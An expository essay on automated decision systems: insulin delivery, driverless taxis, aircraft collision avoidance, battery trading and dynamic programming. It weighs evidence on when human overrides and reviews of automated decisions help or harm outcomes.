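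CamAPS HX uses model predictive control and doesn't need users to announce meals. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis used it for 20 days and their usual insulin treatment for another 20, in random order. Time in range was 52.8% with the automated system and 37.7% without it. One person had a severe episode of low glucose during the automated period, but the program wasn't running at the time. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials and found an average gain of 22 percentage points over conventional insulin delivery. These trials show that automation can improve on ordinary treatment, but they don't isolate the value of announcing meals.

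An insulin system that relies on users to announce meals may do badly when they forget. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, people using a hybrid system ate a meal without the usual dose of insulin. Over an eight-hour period that included the meal, their glucose was in the target range 40% of the time with standard insulin and 49% with a faster type, a difference that could be due to chance.

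Exercise is another problem for fully automated insulin delivery. Type 1 Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* summarises a 12-day trial of a system that needed no manual doses. Time in range rose by about 6 percentage points compared with participants' usual care, which for some was already a hybrid system. But in 16 of 82 supervised exercise sessions, participants' glucose fell so low that they had to stop and take sugar. Some also said they had less control and flexibility.

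According to Lal and colleagues, people who no longer announce meals still have to manage exercise, changes in how strongly their body responds to insulin, and equipment failures. The insulin-delivery program CamAPS HX has optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" buttons that increase or reduce the insulin it delivers, as *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* explains. The program sets each dose automatically, but the wearer supplies information and deals with emergencies.

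Until recently, people could get insulin delivery without meal announcements only through open-source software or a trial. CamDiab has added such a mode to its commercial app, according to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*. The pump maker Insulet has started a trial of its own system with up to 350 adults who have type 2 diabetes, according to Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D*.

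### Driverless taxis

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's article *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Waymo says its safety data show that the cars make roads safer, but the article gives no crash rates.

In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, using police crash records and adjusting for unreported injuries. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

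The last figure is based on only a few crashes, and Waymo employees did the analysis. The adjustment for unreported injuries also affects the comparison, because it raises the human crash rate. Even so, the differences in injury crashes are probably too large to be due to chance.

There is much less evidence about deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 2.4 per 200 million. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would still have about a 9% chance of no deaths over that longer distance. The national average also includes rural roads and motorways, where Waymo's cars have driven little.

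Waymo's cars manoeuvre without human approval. In an ambiguous situation, a car can send a remote worker a question, such as which lane to use around an obstruction, but the car still does the driving. People also decide where the cars may go. The company stopped using freeways after incidents there led to two of its recalls, so the crash record partly depends on human decisions about which roads the software can handle.

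### Aircraft collision avoidance

Dynamic programming can also help to prevent mid-air collisions, and the best-known example is ACAS X. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored it as a successor to TCAS, which used hand-written rules. The designers modelled how two aircraft might move, including unexpected manoeuvres, and assigned penalties to near-collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the best advice for each possible state. The resulting table of advice is the system's policy. In flight, the system estimates the current state and looks up the advice, such as "climb", in the table without doing any planning.

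In Stanford HAI's *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), Mykel Kochenderfer, who helped develop the method, says rigorous analyses found such systems safer and more efficient than anything a team of people could have designed unaided. He gives no figures in the interview, and he compares the systems with what human designers could produce, not with pilots deciding for themselves. Analysts rely heavily on simulated encounters because real near-collisions are rare.

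Pilots usually carry out a collision avoidance system's advice by hand, although the autopilot can do it on some Airbus aircraft. Most collision avoidance is therefore not fully automated by the definition used here. But pilots have only seconds to respond, and they are trained to follow the advice even if an air traffic controller says otherwise.

In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend. The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised. The advice was safe only if both crews followed it, so one crew's override made the other crew's correct response dangerous.

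### Battery trading

Analysts often judge a battery controller by the share of the possible profit that it earns:

share captured = actual profit / profit with perfect foresight

In the first replanning example, perfect foresight would have earned 60 euros, the maximum possible profit. The controller that replanned earned all of it, while sticking to the old plan would have earned 67%.

In 2009, Ramteen Sioshansi and colleagues used past prices from PJM, a large electricity market in the eastern United States, to simulate an operator who planned when to buy and sell electricity using the previous two weeks' prices. This simple method captured about 85% of the profit possible with perfect foresight, because daily price patterns were regular enough that the operator could often choose the right hours without predicting exact prices.

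That simulation is old and left out the battery's own effect on prices. It is a poor guide to markets where prices change every few minutes or where, as in Belgium, many batteries react to the same signal.

A system can also achieve a high share with a bad objective. In the earlier battery-wear example, the two-cycle plan captured all the possible trading income but only 30 of the 35 euros of possible profit after wear. A fair comparison uses the same costs and limits for the achieved and possible figures.

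Software can place battery trades without a person approving each one. The owner still decides how much wear to accept, how much electricity to keep in reserve and when to stop trading.

### Has dynamic programming improved real decisions?

John Rust, an economist who has worked on dynamic programming for decades, found surprisingly few proven cases of it improving decisions (*Has dynamic programming improved decision making?*, 2018). It has hugely influenced research, but companies seem to use it rarely. Rust did not do a systematic survey, and some companies keep their methods secret. Amazon's chief economist, for example, told him that he couldn't discuss the subject.

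Rust's strongest example is a pay plan for 87 contact lens salespeople. They earned commission only on sales between a quarterly quota and a ceiling, and the company raised the quotas of those who sold a lot. Sales tended to be low early in the quarter and rose as people approached their quotas. The researchers Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair used dynamic programming to model how each salesperson would spread their effort over time under different pay plans.

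In the calculations, a separate plan for each person came out best, but the company worried that this would damage morale, which the model did not include. In 2009 it adopted a single plan without quotas or ceilings. Revenue rose by 9%, or about 12 million dollars a year. This is a before-and-after comparison, although Rust notes that the rise came during a deep recession, which would normally have reduced sales.

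Warren Powell and colleagues built a model to help Norfolk Southern, an American freight railway with more than 2,000 locomotives, decide how many to own. The model simulates train delays, repairs and breakdowns. Managers used it for several years, including to shrink the fleet in the recession and expand it afterwards. Calibrating the simulation took years of work, and the published account gives no figure for the profit the model added.

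Rust and Sungjin Cho also studied a Korean car-rental company that replaced its cars after about 2.7 years. Using a model, they recommended keeping the cars roughly twice as long and charging less for older ones, and predicted that profits would rise by 18% to 140%, depending on the type of car. The company tried a version of this at four rural locations, with a 20% discount on cars more than two years old. Average rental revenue there was 12% higher than at six comparison locations. The company chose the four locations itself, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

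In all three cases, software helped people make occasional decisions, and people had the final say. Rust argues that there are few successes because most business problems are too "fuzzy" to write down. A company may not have a clear objective, and much of what matters may be hard to measure. Dynamic programming works better on a well-defined part of a problem. For a steel trader with about 9,000 products, Rust and George Hall solved a separate two-variable problem for each product instead of one problem with 18,000 variables. Splitting the problem this way is reasonable only if the products don't compete for storage space or money.

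In the eight years since the review, large companies have automated many more decisions of this narrower kind, as the stock-control systems at Amazon and Alibaba described earlier show. These systems are consistent with Rust's point about fuzzy problems, because stock levels follow simple arithmetic and the decisions repeat constantly.

### What happens when people can override the program

Companies often let managers override a program in case they have information it lacks. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, tested such overrides at a car parts retailer. A program recommended which parts to remove from which shops, and the retailer's merchants could choose to keep them. For each part, the retailer followed the program's recommendation in a random 15% of the shops and the merchants' decision in the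 rest.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for parts whose sales were still rising but reduced it for mature and declining products, possibly because the program has little sales history to learn from when a part is new, while a merchant may know that more cars will soon need it. For an old part, the sales record contains most of the useful information.

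Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, uses a program that sets discounts to maximise profit for a given revenue target. Managers can lower the resulting prices. In two larger experiments, the company secretly blocked some of these changes (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*).

The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. It included only the half of the managers' changes that the company expected to work worst. Blocking them raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because half of these products lost money at the managers' prices.

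The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked every change managers tried to make in the test group. Revenue from the products they had tried to change fell by 38%, with no clear effect on profit overall. Blocking the half of the overrides ranked better beforehand reduced profit, while blocking the worse half appeared to increase it, though that increase could be due to chance.

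Zalando ranked the overrides by using its own forecasts to compare the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the program's price. This worked even though managers sometimes knew about fashion trends that the forecasts had missed. A company could therefore block the overrides that look worst and allow the others. However, the experiments were short, and three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

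### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The results use Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

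| Comparison | Effect of combining people and AI |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text or other content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but on average the two together did worse than the stronger of them alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

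A simple formula shows when a final human decision helps. If the program is right in a share A of all cases, and people change its answer in a share s of them, the combined accuracy is

A + s(h − a)

where h is how often the people are right in the cases they change and a is how often the program was right in those same cases. What matters is whether they pick the right cases to change.

One study in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. The AI also scored 73% at identifying birds, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

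These experiments may not represent working systems. Most involved choosing from a fixed list of answers, such as the type of bird in a picture, and few resembled planning over many steps. AI has also improved greatly since 2023, so it probably now outperforms people at more tasks. If the pattern still holds, letting people make the final decision would reduce accuracy more often.

Combining the answers of people and AI systems can work better than giving either the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined the answers of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different mistakes.

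The arithmetic is easiest to see with numerical estimates. If two estimates have errors that average zero and have the same standard deviation σ, and the correlation between them is ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ√((1 + ρ)/2)

Independent errors (ρ = 0) reduce this to 0.71σ, while identical errors (ρ = 1) give no improvement. Collecting several opinions takes time. The method also suits a diagnosis better than a plan, because the average of two good plans can be a bad one, such as a route straight into an obstacle that a car could pass on either side.

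### The broken-leg case

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best argument for overrides in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula based on factors such as age and personality gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor's doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would ignore the formula.

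The formula holds for professors in general, but it has no variable for broken legs, which are so rare that past data might not show their effect. A person can easily check whether a professor has a broken leg, and its effect on the outcome is obvious.

The battery's owner could be in the same position after hearing that the grid connection will fail in the fourth hour. By the earlier calculation, the early sale is better than the two-cycle plan only when the chance of failure is above 62.5%, so the owner should override the program only if the report is more likely than that to be true. A notice of planned maintenance would easily meet that threshold, unlike a vague feeling that something might go wrong.

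Meehl also saw the danger in this argument. In a 1989 *Science* article, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which experts could override a statistical formula. The experts usually did worse than if they had always followed it, because they found too many exceptions.

### Why people override when they know nothing extra

People lose confidence in a program after seeing it make a mistake. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. Managers at Zalando told researchers that they sometimes distrusted the company's pricing program because they couldn't see how it reached its prices.

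People can also be overconfident, or use a simpler method to save effort. Zalando's managers always set the same discount for a product in every country, although demand differed. One manager may be responsible for tens of thousands of products, so setting separate prices by hand would be impractical.

Sometimes people override a program because they have a different objective. Rust cites David Romer's study of American football, in which coaches kicked the ball away much more often than was optimal according to dynamic programming. Romer suggests that coaches, or their fans, may dislike a failed gamble more than they value a successful one. The contact-lens company had a better reason to depart from the computed optimum, because its model left out morale. Engineers should check whether an override reveals something missing from the objective before treating it as a mistake.

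People often help more by giving the program a fact than by changing its decision. When someone tells the insulin program about a coming meal, the program calculates the dose. If the battery's owner enters the coming power failure as a constraint, the planner will find the early sale without further help, whereas an owner who stops trading for the day earns nothing.

The program can also keep using a fact someone has entered, whereas an override may correct only one decision. Rust describes a hotel manager whose pricing software sometimes recommended unreasonably high prices for August, a slow month. She could override these recommendations, but the software kept making the same mistake until she called the company that supplied it.

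### When to leave people out

Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, proposes criteria for whether a person should approve decisions ("in the loop"), supervise them ("on the loop") or have no part in them ("out of the loop"). Ivanov recommends leaving people out of quick, frequent and standardised decisions where mistakes do little harm and the setting is well defined. In Ivanov's view, complex decisions with very uncertain outcomes and serious ethical questions need a person in or on the loop, and people should make the decisions that require a high degree of transparency. The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't test whether organisations that follow these criteria get better results.

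Reversibility should be considered separately from the size of the harm. A system can often correct a small mistake at the next step, but a mistake that nobody can undo may deserve a check even if it is cheap. The systems described above compare as follows:

| System | Time for a decision | Possible harm | Can later decisions undo it? | How well defined is the setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plant | About a minute | Lost production, sometimes accidents | Usually | Well |
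| Insulin pump | Minutes | Dangerous glucose levels | Partly, since nobody can take insulin back out | Fairly well, except for meals, exercise and illness |
| Driverless taxi | A fraction of a second | Injury or death | Often not | Poorly |
| Collision avoidance | Seconds | Many deaths | No | Well |
| Battery trading | Minutes to an hour | Lost money | Often, at a cost | Well, unless other traders react |

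Battery trading fits Ivanov's criteria for leaving people out, but driverless taxis don't, because the harm can be severe and the setting is open-ended. Still, requiring a person to approve each steering movement would make the car unusable. When decisions are both fast and dangerous, people can contribute more by deciding beforehand where the system may operate and what it should do if it fails.

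For slower decisions, the value of a human check can be estimated. It is worth having if

b × d × L > (1 − b) × m × H + C

Here b is the share of the program's decisions that are bad, d is the chance that the reviewer corrects a bad one, and L is the loss this avoids. On the other side, m is the chance that the reviewer spoils a good decision, H is the resulting loss, and C is the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay.

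Suppose one decision in a thousand is bad. A reviewer catches half of the bad decisions but also spoils one good decision in a hundred, which costs 50 euros each time. Each review also costs 50 cents in time. If a bad decision costs 500 euros, reviewing saves 25 cents per decision and costs about a euro. If a bad decision costs 5,000 euros, reviewing saves 2.50 euros and is worthwhile. The override experiments suggest that the share of good decisions reviewers spoil is often too large to ignore. A company can measure it as Zalando and the car-parts retailer did, by ignoring a random share of the overrides and comparing the results.

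Some mistakes are so obvious that a simple limit can catch them without a human reviewer. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that pricing programs offered for 23 million dollars in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's, while the competitor's program charged 1.2706 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27%, enough to take a 100-dollar book to 23 million dollars in 52 rounds. A person would have noticed the error, but a maximum price would also have stopped the increases. Neither program planned ahead, though a planner with a bad model of its competitor could make a similar mistake.

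Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents or a specific law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more of these decisions, provided that people can obtain human intervention, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records.
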